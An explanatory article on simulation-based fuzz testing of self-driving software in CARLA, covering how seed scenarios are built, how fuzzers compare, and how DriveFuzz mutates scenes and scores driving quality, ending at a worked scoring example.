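# Fuzz testing of self-driving systems in the CARLA simulator: starting scenarios, mutation and fair comparison

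## What is fuzz testing of a self-driving system in CARLA?

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, finds faults in software by running it on many altered inputs and watching for failures. For self-driving software, the input is a traffic scene in a simulator, made up of a street map, a route for the car, other road users, a road surface and weather. A program called a fuzzer changes the scene, lets the self-driving software drive through it, and checks whether the car hit something, broke a traffic rule or got stuck. The fuzzer then uses what happened on that drive to guide the next change. Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator from 2017.

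Researchers use simulators because finding rare failures on real roads is slow and expensive. *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2026 comparison of five fuzzers by Yang, Zhou and Chen, cites an estimate that a proper reliability assessment needs hundreds of millions of miles of road testing. Few of those miles would include a near-collision at a junction in fog, which a simulator can stage on demand without injuring anyone.

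### From files to traffic scenes

Ordinary fuzzing usually works on files. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe the usual cycle in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*. The fuzzer starts with a few valid input files and runs the program on each. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file for a person to study. If the program doesn't crash but executes code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps the file as promising. It then makes new files from the promising ones by flipping bits, adding to numbers or swapping in other values, and repeats the cycle. The share of the code that the inputs have reached is called code coverage, and the fuzzer uses it to guide the search.

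Randomly flipping bits is of little use in a traffic scene because the values in a scenario (one complete test case) stand for objects. Careless changes produce overlapping cars or a pedestrian who suddenly appears a metre from the bumper. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, which introduced the fuzzer DriveFuzz, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) therefore kept road users' starting positions a few metres apart and capped their speeds.

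Failure is also harder to define for a self-driving system than for an ordinary program, because a car crash may be the other driver's fault. Hu and colleagues' tool determined which party caused a collision before storing the case as risky. A rule that determines whether a drive contains a failure is called an oracle, and an event that the oracle flags is called a violation.

A fuzzer can steer its search with a feedback score, a number computed from a drive and used to choose what to change next. Self-driving software runs the same loops whatever the traffic is doing, so, as Kim and colleagues argue, its code coverage soon levels off and reveals little about how much the fuzzer has explored. Fuzzers for driving mostly use the car's behaviour instead. Hu and colleagues kept scenarios in which the car reached new places on the road. Kim and colleagues counted signs of bad driving, such as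 hard braking, and measured how close the car came to other road users.

The last difference is speed. A fuzzer for a small program can try thousands of inputs a second. A driving fuzzer has to load a map, start the driving software and wait for the car to finish its route, which can take minutes. DriveFuzz, for example, reports a stationary car only after it has stood still for 60 seconds. At two minutes a drive, one simulator can run 720 scenarios a day, so a wasted mutation matters far more than in ordinary fuzzing.

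### The software under test

A driving fuzzer tests an autonomous driving system (ADS), the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. The ADS drives a simulated car called the ego vehicle. Every other vehicle or pedestrian is called an NPC (non-player character).

A modular ADS divides the work among separate parts, which Kim and colleagues describe as four layers. The sensing layer collects data from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner), radar and satellite positioning. The perception layer works out where the car is and what surrounds it. The planning layer chooses a path, and the actuation layer, which other authors call control, converts the path into commands. Each layer uses the output of earlier layers, so faults can combine. In the version of Autoware that Kim and colleagues tested in 2022, perception measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre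 of the ego vehicle, and the planner ignored the vehicle's width and length. Neither fault did visible harm by itself, but together they made the car clip a stationary obstacle with the edge of its bumper while turning. Tests of single layers can easily miss such combined faults, which is the main argument for fuzzing the whole system at once.

The two modular systems that fuzzing papers test most are Autoware and Apollo, which are both open source. Autoware runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, a common framework for passing messages between the parts of a robot. Apollo comes from the Chinese company Baidu, and CARLA has a bridge that lets Apollo drive in the simulator.

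An end-to-end ADS replaces most of this chain with a neural network trained on examples of driving, so when it fails, researchers have no separate planner to inspect. Yang and colleagues tested two such systems. InterFuser, from 2023, combines data from several sensors in a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. It is only loosely end-to-end, because it produces readable intermediate results and a separate controller keeps its actions within a safe set. LMDrive, from 2024, is built around a large language model that can process images. It takes camera and lidar data along with driving instructions in plain language, and produces control signals.

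Yang and colleagues chose these two and Autoware because their code and model weights are public and they work with CARLA. Those are sensible criteria for a repeatable study, but they exclude the closed systems that commercial robotaxi companies run. Researchers now have more systems to choose from. The testing platform Drivora (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) comes with twelve ADSs, including modular, end-to-end and vision-language systems.

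The distinction between the two designs is also changing. *自動運転ソフト「Autoware 2.0」公開 AI方式に対応、ティアフォーが開発主導* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported that Autoware 2.0 became public on 2 November 2026, with an option in which AI proposes candidate paths alongside the older rule-based method. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes it as a multi-tier roadmap from TIER IV, the company that leads Autoware's development. Either way, the Autoware results of Kim and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues are for earlier versions.

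### What CARLA supplies

The Computer Vision Center and the non-profit Embodied AI Foundation develop and maintain CARLA. It uses the Unreal game engine to draw the world and compute its physics. Its maps follow OpenDRIVE, a standard format for describing roads and lanes. A fuzzer can query a map for spawn points, where a vehicle can safely appear, and waypoints, which are positions along the lanes that a program can join into a route. To create a new driving task, a fuzzer can therefore pick two valid locations at random and let the ADS find its way between them.

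CARLA also supplies traffic. NPC vehicles can drive on an autopilot that follows the rules of the road and has perfect knowledge of the surrounding traffic, so they drive well unless the fuzzer replaces the autopilot with a more aggressive controller. Weather is a set of numbers for cloud, rain, fog, wind, wetness and the position of the sun. To detect failures, CARLA has one virtual sensor that reports collisions and another that reports when the car crosses a lane marking. For speeding, running red lights and long standstills, Yang and colleagues found that the developers of different fuzzers had written different rules.

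The CARLA Leaderboard, opened to the public with CARLA's *release 0.9.10* (2020), is a benchmark that runs each ADS along predefined routes with prepared traffic situations and ranks the results. Cheng and colleagues point out that its scenarios are static, handwritten scripts. These suit a ranking because every ADS should face the same test. A fuzzer instead keeps the ADS fixed and searches for scenes that this ADS handles badly.

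CARLA has had two lines of development, so a higher version number doesn't always mean a newer release. CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) moved the simulator to Unreal Engine 5.5 in December 2024. The older line continued on Unreal Engine 4.26, and its next version, 0.9.16, added a direct connection to ROS 2 in September 2025 (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). Version 0.9.16 was still the latest on CARLA's own list in April 2026. In November, TIER IV (2026) announced that it had contributed to native Autoware support in CARLA 1.0. Research setups lag behind these releases. In May 2026, the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_carla_interface*, which connects Autoware to the simulator, still listed CARLA 0.9.15, released in November 2023, as its supported version.

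### The end of LGSVL

LGSVL, also known as the SVL simulator, was once a serious rival to CARLA. AV-Fuzzer, the earliest of the twelve driving fuzzers that Yang and colleagues list, ran on it. Maintenance of LGSVL stopped in 2022, and some of its maps and other assets became hard to obtain. The table arranges the twelve fuzzers by year of publication and by simulator.

| Year | CARLA | LGSVL | SimControl (Apollo's own simulator) |
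|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | AV-Fuzzer | |
| 2022 | DriveFuzz, SAMOTA | MOSAT, LawBreaker | |
| 2023 | AutoFuzz | AutoFuzz, scenoRITA | Doppel |
| 2024 | ScenarioFuzz, TM-Fuzzer, FuzzScene | VioHawk | |

Yang and colleagues could include AV-Fuzzer because other researchers had rewritten its strategy for CARLA, but they left out the five fuzzers that depended on LGSVL or SimControl. An open-source descendant of LGSVL exists, but they judged that it would take significant effort to make it reliable, and its ageing engine might give different results for the same input.

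CARLA had advantages even before its rival was abandoned. Kim and colleagues chose it for its active development, realistic maps, range of sensors, fine control over scenarios and support for ROS. Yang and colleagues add that regular updates make it more stable and less prone to inconsistent results than an abandoned simulator. However, DriveFuzz found three faults in CARLA itself in 2022, one of which was that simulation results occasionally varied.

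By 2026, researchers had shifted their efforts towards shared platforms on which several fuzzers can run under the same conditions. Drivora is one such platform, and Yang and colleagues built another, ADSFuzzEval, for their comparison.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a scenario puts the ego vehicle on a street in Town01, one of CARLA's maps, with a goal 150 metres away and a van parked near the route. This is the seed scenario, the starting point for the fuzzer's changes. CARLA loads the map, sets the weather and places the vehicles, and then the ADS starts. In a continuous loop, CARLA computes what the car's sensors would register, the ADS sends back steering, throttle and brake commands, and CARLA moves the scene forward by a fraction of a second. The simulation may run slower than real time, so Kim and colleagues tied the ADS to the simulator's clock. Otherwise, a slow graphics card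 could make the ADS seem slow.

The oracle checks for violations throughout the drive. Suppose the car reaches its goal without a violation but passes 40 centimetres from the van. If the feedback score depends on the closest approach, this drive ranks as more promising than one that left two metres of space, and the fuzzer selects it for further work. The fuzzer then mutates the scenario, for example by moving the van a little further into the lane or adding fog. Some fuzzers also use crossover, which assembles a new scenario from parts of two old ones. The fuzzer runs the new scenarios in the simulator and records a violation if the car hits the van in one of them. The loop continues until it meets a stopping rule, commonly a time limit or a maximum number of generations (rounds of selection and mutation). A campaign is one run of one fuzzer on one ADS, from the first seed scenario to the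 stop.

Yang and colleagues point out that four inputs to this loop are not part of the fuzzer: the ADS, the seed scenarios, the oracles and the stopping rule. The fuzzer's own contribution is how it scores, selects and changes scenarios. This distinction matters when comparing fuzzers, because one that starts at busy junctions may report more collisions than one that starts on empty straight roads, even if its mutations are worse. Yang and colleagues found that studies tended to use the same ADS and stopping rule, but that seed scenarios and oracles varied between fuzzers.

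"Seed" can also mean a random seed, the number that initialises a random number generator. Fuzzers use random numbers to decide, for example, which NPC to move and how far. Two campaigns can therefore start with identical seed scenarios but differ from the first mutation because their random seeds differ. Giving two fuzzers the same random seed doesn't give them the same starting scenes either, since each program uses its random numbers differently. Researchers have to supply the scenes themselves, as a fixed seed dataset, and then repeat the campaign to see how much of the result was due to chance. Kim and colleagues reported averages over repeated runs when they measured DriveFuzz's effectiveness and speed, because chance could skew a single run.

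## Where do the starting scenarios come from?

Every fuzzing campaign needs at least one seed scenario. Some developers pick two random points on a map. Others write a traffic situation by hand, take a benchmark route, extract a junction from the road network or reuse a failure that an earlier campaign found. The choice determines which roads the ego vehicle encounters and how much traffic is there before the fuzzer changes anything.

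### Two points on a map

The simplest seed is a start and a goal. Yang and colleagues list DriveFuzz, TM-Fuzzer, SAMOTA and Doppel as fuzzers that choose both at random. Choosing them this way requires no knowledge of the ADS.

The 40 seeds behind DriveFuzz's 2022 results were not fully random. Kim and colleagues first picked five kinds of road (urban streets, highways, interchanges, intersections and roundabouts) and then drew eight pairs of points near each kind. Drawing from whole maps would probably have produced few roundabouts. Every seed had sunny weather and no NPCs or puddles, which DriveFuzz adds later. Puddles in DriveFuzz are invisible patches of slippery road.

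Kim and colleagues also ran the ADS under test through each seed before fuzzing. If the ADS couldn't finish the route without a violation, they discarded the seed and drew another pair of points. A violation during the campaign is therefore probably related to what the fuzzer added. But the check also makes the seeds depend on the ADS. If Autoware can handle a certain roundabout and another system can't, the roundabout stays in Autoware's seed set and drops out of the other's. That does little harm when testing one ADS, but it would distort a comparison between two.

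Random seeds also differ in how much traffic they contain. TM-Fuzzer starts with random weather but no NPCs, because it adds vehicles while the ego vehicle is driving. SAMOTA and Doppel start with vehicles and pedestrians on random routes.

### Situations written by hand

AutoFuzz starts from situations known to be dangerous. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, took crash types from a report by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The most frequent type they list, with 975,000 crashes, involves a leading vehicle that has stopped. From the report they designed five situations:

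- turning right while the car in front slows down or stops
- turning left at a junction without traffic lights
- crossing a junction without traffic lights
- changing lane
- turning left at a junction with traffic lights

The first four ran in CARLA. The fifth ran in the SVL simulator, with Apollo as the ADS.

A description such as "the car in front stops" is too vague to simulate, so Zhong and colleagues turned each one into a set of parameters with allowed ranges. In this example, they placed the other car ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane and required the other car's later speed to be lower than its initial speed. Any values drawn from those ranges produce the intended situation. The left turn with traffic lights has 11 parameters, the crossing without lights has 47, and the other three scenarios have 26 each.

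A fixed situation still leaves many parameter values to search. In one example, the car in front hides a pedestrian from the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle hits the pedestrian when the front car drives at 3 metres per second, but not when it drives at 2 or 4.

Zhong and colleagues also checked their situations, but less strictly than Kim and colleagues. With no other road users present, each ADS reached its destination without a violation. With traffic, it succeeded in some versions and failed in others, which is what a fuzzer needs. By default, AutoFuzz ran 500 simulations just to collect an initial pool of concrete scenarios.

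AV-Fuzzer also starts from a hand-made scene. Kim and colleagues read its source code and found two NPC vehicles that always began in the same positions. As Yang and colleagues point out, predefined scenes like this limit the variety of the tests that follow, but random routes may use a lot of simulation time on uneventful road.

### Benchmark routes

A CARLA Leaderboard route comes with its traffic situations already scripted, so it fixes even more in advance than AutoFuzz's five situations do. According to Yang and colleagues, the Leaderboard's situations also follow an NHTSA crash classification, and include lane changes, junctions and giving way to emergency vehicles. A fuzzer can use such a route as a seed, but it then has to work with the Leaderboard's software for running scenarios. Yang and colleagues left AutoFuzz out of their comparison because its code was so closely tied to the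 Leaderboard that giving it a different starting scenario would have been difficult.

### Regions cut from the road network

ScenarioFuzz gets its seeds from the map. In *Dance of the ADS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) criticised DriveFuzz because two random points can be so far apart that each test covers a huge area, and because it places NPCs near the start without any information about where they could sensibly drive. The first criticism applies more to the general method than to the 40 seeds Kim and colleagues used, which they had drawn around particular road features.

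Wang and colleagues call their alternative map crawling. It works as follows:

1. The program reads the map's OpenDRIVE file and builds a graph in which the nodes are waypoints and the links show which waypoint leads to which.
2. It finds all the traffic lights and clusters them by location. Each cluster marks a junction with lights, and the waypoints nearest to it become a region.
3. It clusters the remaining waypoints by location, which gives regions without traffic lights. Handling the lights first stops the program from splitting or merging these junctions by mistake.
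4. It classifies each region's road type from its best-connected waypoint.
5. It stores the region's waypoints, traffic lights, road type, centre and feasible paths, along with details such as nearby signs and permitted lane changes.

Wang and colleagues needed 223.2 seconds to do this for five maps, about 1.5 times the 150 seconds that DriveFuzz averaged per test in 2022. A tester can then ask for a junction with traffic lights in Town03, for example, and ScenarioFuzz picks a matching region at random.

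Wang and colleagues describe ScenarioFuzz as fuzzing without a predefined scenario, whereas Yang and colleagues list its ego route as "predefined". Both descriptions are defensible, because the stored seed limits where the car can drive and which paths it can follow but doesn't specify the weather, the NPCs or a single route. ScenarioFuzz adds those when it mutates the seed.

### Old failures as new seeds

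A tester who has already run a fuzzer can also use the scenarios in which the ADS failed as seeds. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao et al., 2026) uses them for regression testing, which means rerunning tests after a software change to see whether an old fault is still there. One recorded crash is weak evidence for this purpose. If it no longer happens after an update, the developers may have fixed the fault or only shifted the timing by a fraction of a second. Cao and colleagues therefore want a set of variants that all fail for the same reason.

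Running DriveFuzz 1,000 times on Autoware produced 169 drives with at least one violation. The violations were labelled as running a red light (150), lane invasion (76), collision (23) and getting stuck (10), and some drives had several labels. Thirty of these failures were chosen as seeds, with the rare kinds deliberately oversampled.

A large language model explained the failure in each seed, such as an NPC partly blocking the ego vehicle's path. Six language models then each proposed two variants of each seed, 360 in total. They described changes to the traffic, route or weather, and a conventional program turned the descriptions into DriveFuzz scenario files and checked that the scenarios were physically possible.

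Only 178 of the 360 variants produced any violation, and a violation didn't necessarily reproduce the original failure. In one case, the original failure was a collision with an NPC on the ego vehicle's route. A language model given only the "collision" label and a summary of the scene produced a variant in which the ego vehicle ran a red light instead.

Two doctoral students reviewed half of the variants, one for each combination of seed and language model. They compared these with 180 variants that the same models had written without the explanation.

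| Reviewers' judgement | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same cause, clearly preserved | 65 (36%) | 53 (29%) |
| Partly preserved or borderline | 34 (19%) | 27 (15%) |
| Not preserved | 81 (45%) | 100 (56%) |

The difference in clear successes could easily be chance (p = 0.104). When Cao and colleagues added the borderline cases, the difference became significant (p = 0.011). This result is probably weaker than it looks, because the 180 pairs come from only 30 failures, and six variants of the same failure aren't independent. For seeds that involved a collision, the explanation didn't help with clear successes, as 11% of the variants preserved the cause with the explanation and 15% without it.

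Complicated failures were the hardest to reproduce. The method clearly preserved the cause in 62.5% of variants when the original drive had one kind of violation, but in only 5.6% when it had three. Nine of the 30 seeds had no clear success with any of the six models. One model was then given the earlier results and made four more rounds of attempts, which produced clear successes for three of the nine.

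These seeds would be a poor choice for comparing fuzzers, and Cao and colleagues don't propose them for that. DriveFuzz found all of them, so a comparison that started from them would partly measure how well each fuzzer can build on DriveFuzz's results.

### What a seed file leaves out

Copying the same seed files is not enough to give every fuzzer the same seeds, because the files contain too little information. Yang and colleagues print an example in DriveFuzz's format. The table shows all of its fields, with the numbers rounded.

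| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `map` | Town01 | The CARLA map to load |
| `sp_x`, `sp_y`, `sp_z` | 195.00, 195.27, 0.30 | Start position, in metres |
| `pitch`, `yaw`, `roll` | 0, 180, 0 | Orientation at the start, in degrees (yaw is the direction the car faces) |
| `wp_x`, `wp_y`, `wp_z` | 210.87, 199.44, 0.30 | Goal position, in metres |
| `wp_yaw` | 0 | Direction of travel at the goal, in degrees |

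The goal is 15.9 metres from the start along one axis and 4.2 metres along the other, so the straight-line distance is √(15.9² + 4.2²), or about 16.4 metres. But the car faces 180 degrees and the goal faces 0. The goal is behind the car, about a lane's width to the side, in what looks like the lane for oncoming traffic. A car that obeys the lane directions can't reverse to it and may have to drive around a block. The straight-line distance is therefore a poor estimate of the length of the drive, which matters for the datasets below.

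The file has no fields for NPCs, pedestrians, puddles or weather. Two fuzzers could load the same file correctly and still start with different scenes, because each adds its own traffic.

Yang and colleagues could have used a richer format, such as OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard for describing traffic situations, or Scenic, a programming language for the same purpose. They decided against both because the fuzzers don't use them. Most fuzzers call CARLA's functions directly and keep scenarios in their own data structures, and TM-Fuzzer determines much of its traffic only during the drive. Requiring a standard format would have changed how the fuzzers work, which would have spoiled the comparison in another way.

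### A common model

Yang and colleagues instead defined a scenario that covers everything the existing fuzzers can set, and rewrote the part of each fuzzer that loads seeds. They write a scenario as

S = (*ev*, *NV*, *PE*, *PU*, *wc*)

where:

- *ev* is the ego vehicle, with a vehicle model, a start and an end.
- *NV* is the set of NPC vehicles, each with a model, a start, an end and a behaviour.
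- *PE* is the set of pedestrians, described in the same way.
- *PU* is the set of puddles, each with a size, a location and a friction coefficient.
- *wc* is the weather, including the position of the sun.

S doesn't include the map, because Yang and colleagues generate a separate set of scenarios for each map. It also leaves out the timing of traffic lights and when each NPC sets off. The Drivora platform includes both in its own template. Cheng and colleagues call this template OpenScenario, but it isn't the industry standard of almost the same name.

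Drivora's seed generator fills in much less than the template allows. A user specifies the number of seeds, a town, and a minimum and maximum route length (50 and 200 metres in the published example). The resulting seeds define only the ego vehicle's route and the region of the map, leaving the traffic to the fuzzer.

### Making one seed

The generator that Yang and colleagues built fills in all five parts of S. The example below uses invented values and a map where the streets meet at right angles.

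**Ego vehicle.** The generator places waypoints every 5 metres along each road and draws two at random as the start and the goal. They must be between 100 and 200 metres apart in a straight line. Yang and colleagues reason that a very short route may give the car no chance to fail, while a long one delays the feedback the fuzzer needs. If the two points are only 50 metres apart, for example, the generator rejects them and draws again. It would accept a start at (0, 0) and a goal at (120, 90), which are 150 metres apart, even though the car has to drive at least 210 metres along the streets. After choosing the route, the generator picks a vehicle model at random.

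**NPC vehicle.** Each scenario gets one NPC vehicle, and the generator chooses one of three rules for placing it:

- *NearBy*, which DriveFuzz and TM-Fuzzer use, draws waypoints until the NPC starts between 5 and 40 metres from the ego vehicle's start.
- *Intersect*, which comes from Doppel, draws until the NPC's route crosses the ego vehicle's route.
- *Random* accepts any two waypoints.

Suppose the generator chooses NearBy. A first candidate 90 metres away fails, and a second at (25, 0) passes. The NPC also gets a random model and one of three behaviours: driving on autopilot, heading straight for its goal regardless of traffic ("linear") or staying where it is ("immobile"). Here the generator picks "immobile", so a stationary car now sits 25 metres from the start and may well be in the ego vehicle's lane.

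The procedure for pedestrians is the same, but without the Intersect rule. Pedestrians stay on the pavement, so their routes don't cross the ego vehicle's. The example has one pedestrian, who starts 12 metres away and walks in a straight line.

To create a puddle, the generator picks a location from a set of waypoints, a size of up to 400 centimetres and a friction coefficient between 0 and 10. The size limit and friction range come from DriveFuzz's settings. In the example, the puddle's size is 250 centimetres and its friction coefficient is 2.

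**Weather.** Cloud, rain, wetness, fog and wind each get a random value from 0 to 100, and the sun gets two random angles. Yang and colleagues don't describe any rule linking these values, so the example can combine heavy rain (85) with an almost clear sky (10).

The seed is now complete, and every fuzzer can load the same one. Yang and colleagues don't describe a trial run like the one Kim and colleagues used. Without a trial run, a fuzzer could record a violation before it mutates anything. For example, if the stationary car blocks the lane and the ADS can't get around it, the ego vehicle may stand still until the oracle reports it as stuck.

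### The four datasets

Yang and colleagues used this generator to make two datasets of 100 scenarios for Town01 and two for Town05. Town01 is a simple map with single-lane roads, and Town05 has multi-lane roads and highway sections. The two datasets for each map differ only in their random seed.

| | Town01, set 1 | Town01, set 2 | Town05, set 1 | Town05, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route (m) | 85.00 | 96.66 | 122.29 | 128.88 |
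| Average route (m) | 515.45 | 539.76 | 404.85 | 361.00 |
| Longest route (m) | 1,404.78 | 1,437.25 | 1,365.50 | 1,249.91 |
| Map waypoints on the planned routes | 66.73% | 68.32% | 46.11% | 49.19% |
| Crossings of ego and NPC routes | 42 | 66 | 52 | 35 |
| Average starting distance to the NPC (m) | 123.73 | 118.36 | 101.93 | 94.15 |
| Farthest starting distance to the NPC (m) | 410.72 | 497.20 | 354.75 | 365.78 |
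| NPCs starting within 40 m | 49 | 54 | 54 | 57 |

Each Town01 dataset includes all 12 of the map's T-junctions, and each Town05 dataset includes all 9 T-junctions and all 13 crossroads. The scenarios are spread fairly evenly over noon, sunset and night, and rain is more common than clear or cloudy weather.

Traffic is much sparser. There is about one route crossing for every two scenarios, although Yang and colleagues call the dataset's total substantial. They also argue that the NPC is "consistently detectable" because its average distance is within the range of typical sensors, which is under 200 metres, but an average can't guarantee that when some NPCs start more than 350 metres away. In many of these scenarios, the ego vehicle probably starts with no other vehicle nearby, so the fuzzer has to create the danger.

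The two datasets for one map also differ more than you would expect, given that they were made the same way. In Town01, the first has 42 route crossings and the second has 66. Yang and colleagues treat the datasets as having consistent basic properties, which is fair for route lengths and junctions but harder to defend for encounters with other traffic.

The generator's distance limit doesn't match the lengths of its routes. Routes average between 361 and 540 metres, far above the stated maximum of 200, so the limit presumably applies to the straight line between start and goal. A straight-line limit serves its purpose less well, because at 30 kilometres an hour the routes take anywhere from about ten seconds to almost three minutes. It also doesn't explain the shortest routes. A road can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, yet both Town01 datasets contain a route of less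 than 100 metres, which is too short to meet the minimum. The program may have measured the route between slightly different points from the ones it used for the limit, but Yang and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

The other setting is the position of the sun. Yang and colleagues give a range of 0 to 360 degrees for its altitude and −90 to 90 degrees for its azimuth. These ranges look swapped, because altitude is the height above or below the horizon, which only runs from −90 to 90, and azimuth is the compass direction, which runs through the full 360. The mistake has no effect on the experiments if it is only in the text, but if it is also in the program, the sun was confined to half of the compass and some of its altitudes were meaningless. Anyone who wants to rebuild the datasets should take both settings from the scripts that made them, which Yang and colleagues have published.

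## How does DriveFuzz turn a starting scenario into a failure?

DriveFuzz starts from an almost empty street and makes it harder to drive by adding one road user or slippery patch at a time. For each addition, it tries several versions and keeps the one in which the ego vehicle drove worst before adding the next. It doesn't need the source code of the ADS, because it only sets up the scene and monitors the car's movement. The first version, from 2022, was about 2,300 lines of Python, plus 48 lines of script to connect Autoware.

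### What DriveFuzz can change

The seed scenario fixes the map and the ego vehicle's route, so DriveFuzz tests other roads only when it moves to another seed. It can change three other things, which Kim and colleagues chose so that together they stress every layer of a modular ADS.

| Part of the scenario | What DriveFuzz sets | Layers directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| NPC | Vehicle or pedestrian, navigation type, start, destination, target speed, trajectory | Sensing, perception, planning |
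| Puddle | Location, size, friction | Planning, actuation |
| Weather | Rain, cloud, wind, fog, wetness, puddle, and the sun's azimuth and altitude | Sensing, perception |

"Puddle" appears twice because it refers to both a weather setting, which affects what the sensors pick up, and objects that DriveFuzz adds, which affect only the tyres' grip.

Each NPC has one of four navigation types. Three of them also appear in Yang and colleagues' seed generator. These are autopilot, linear (straight to the goal, regardless of traffic) and immobile. The fourth, manoeuvre, is available only to vehicles and is a timed sequence of moves, such as driving forward and then switching to the left lane.

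DriveFuzz chooses all of an NPC's properties at random when creating it. Later mutations can change any of them except its type (vehicle or pedestrian) and how it navigates. For example, a mutation can place a parked van in a different spot but can't make it drive.

### The search, step by step

Two settings control the length of the search. *N_p* is the number of versions DriveFuzz tries in each cycle, and *N_c* is the maximum number of cycles for each seed.

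1. DriveFuzz takes a seed scenario.
2. It adds one new NPC or puddle.
3. It makes a version of the scenario by mutating the new object or the weather, and runs it in the simulator.
4. If the drive contains a violation, DriveFuzz saves the scenario and moves to the next seed. Otherwise, it gives the drive a score.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has run *N_p* versions, each made from the same parent.
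6. It keeps the version with the lowest score and returns to step 2.
7. If *N_c* cycles pass without a violation, it gives up on the seed.

With five cycles of four versions each, for example, DriveFuzz runs at most 20 drives per seed. Twenty drives take 50 minutes at the 2022 average of 150 seconds a drive, and the last ones contain five added objects.

*DriveFuzz*, the slides for a conference talk by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022), gives a short example. Four versions of a scenario in the first round score 100, 100, 100 and 88, so DriveFuzz selects the version that scored 88. It then makes new versions of that scenario, and one of them ends in a collision.

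The search is greedy, meaning that it keeps only the least safe version from each cycle and never goes back to an earlier one. DriveFuzz also resets the score to beat at the start of each cycle, so it never compares a new version with its parent. If the new NPC is a slow car that holds the ego vehicle back and makes every version safer, DriveFuzz still builds on the least safe of these versions, even when the previous scenario was more promising. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck in a local optimum, a scenario that scores worse than its neighbours but doesn't lead to a failure.

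### Four mutation strategies

A strategy determines what DriveFuzz adds in step 2. A tester can use one strategy throughout or let DriveFuzz pick one at random each time. The last column below shows, for each strategy, how many new bugs from the 2022 evaluation Kim and colleagues list under that strategy alone.

| Strategy | What it adds | Bugs listed under it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial manoeuvre | Nearby vehicles that make moves such as cutting in | 3 |
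| Congestion | Law-abiding NPCs on autopilot | 1 |
| Entropy | Linear or immobile NPCs | 4 |
| Instability | Puddles | 2 |

The other 23 of the 33 new bugs appeared under all four strategies. The division between strategies is also less clear than it looks. Kim and colleagues found that both systems they tested failed to avoid vehicles approaching from the side, but they list this fault under entropy for one system and adversarial manoeuvre for the other.

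### Ruling out impossible scenes

Random placement could easily produce a crash that no driver could avoid. DriveFuzz therefore loads every object before the drive starts, so nothing can suddenly appear during the drive, and then applies two constraints.

The spatial constraint sets a minimum gap between road users' starting positions (5 metres in the slides' example) and keeps road users from overlapping with buildings or traffic lights. If a position breaks this constraint, DriveFuzz draws another. It needed about 300 retries per drive on average and 2,000 in an extreme case, but these calculations take little time compared with a simulation.

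The temporal constraint caps speed, for example at 20 miles an hour (32 km/h) for NPC vehicles and 6 miles an hour (10 km/h) for pedestrians. The constraints and the navigation types together rule out a pedestrian who stands still until the car arrives and then leaps in front of it. But on the highway seeds, a cap of 20 miles an hour also rules out ordinary highway traffic.

Even with these constraints, it can be unclear who is to blame for a crash. A linear NPC can still drive into the back of the ego vehicle, and DriveFuzz reports the collision. Kim and colleagues count this as a fault in the ADS, because its lidar covers every direction and it could have tried to accelerate or steer away. Four of the 30 bugs they found in driving systems are failures to avoid a vehicle coming from behind or the side. Better software might avoid some of these crashes, but people would rarely blame a human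 driver for being hit from behind.

### The driving quality score

When a drive ends without a violation, DriveFuzz still needs to know how close it came to one. Kim and colleagues took the idea for their score from car insurers, some of which set premiums by counting how often a customer brakes, accelerates or turns hard. The score is

score = −(#ha + #hb + #ht + #os + #us + *c*/*md*)

where:

- **#ha** (hard acceleration) is the number of frames in which the car accelerates forward at 0.6 *g* or more. Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so the threshold is about 5.9 m/s², enough to reach 60 miles an hour in under five seconds.
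- **#hb** (hard braking) is the number of frames in which the car slows down at 0.6 *g* or more.
- **#ht** (hard turns) is the number of frames in which the steering wheel angle is at least 20 and the car's sideways speed divided by that angle is at least 0.18.
- **#os** (oversteer) is the number of frames in which the oversteer indicator is at least 0.4. Oversteer means that the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns more than the driver steered.
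- **#us** (understeer) is the same count for understeer, in which the front tyres lose grip and the car turns too little.
- ***md*** is the shortest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user during the drive.
- ***c*** is a number that the tester chooses to set how much that distance matters.

The 0.6 threshold is the upper end of a range that NHTSA has used, while Kim and colleagues set the turning thresholds by experiment. The two steering indicators run from 0 to 1. DriveFuzz uses fuzzy logic to calculate them from the steering angle, forward speed, rate of turn and sideways acceleration. Fuzzy logic, which is unrelated to fuzzing, allows a statement such as "the car is oversteering" to be partly true. An exact calculation would need a detailed model of each car and its tyres.

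The terms count frames rather than events. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, the car slid across a puddle while turning left, and DriveFuzz detected understeer in three frames, so one skid lowered the score by three points. Braking hard for one second lowers the score by 20 points at 20 frames a second but by only 10 at 10 frames a second, while the distance term hardly changes. Changing the simulator's frame rate can therefore change which scenario DriveFuzz keeps.

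### A worked example

Suppose two versions of a scenario differ slightly in where a van is parked. In drive A, the ego vehicle passes smoothly but very close to the van. In drive B, it brakes and swerves but leaves plenty of room. The numbers are invented, and *c* = 10.

| | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-braking frames | 0 | 6 |
| Hard-turn frames | 0 | 2 |
| Other counted frames | 0 | 0 |
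| Closest approach (*md*) | 0.4 m | 2 m |
| *c*/*md* | 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |
| Score | −25 | −(6 + 2 + 5) = −13 |

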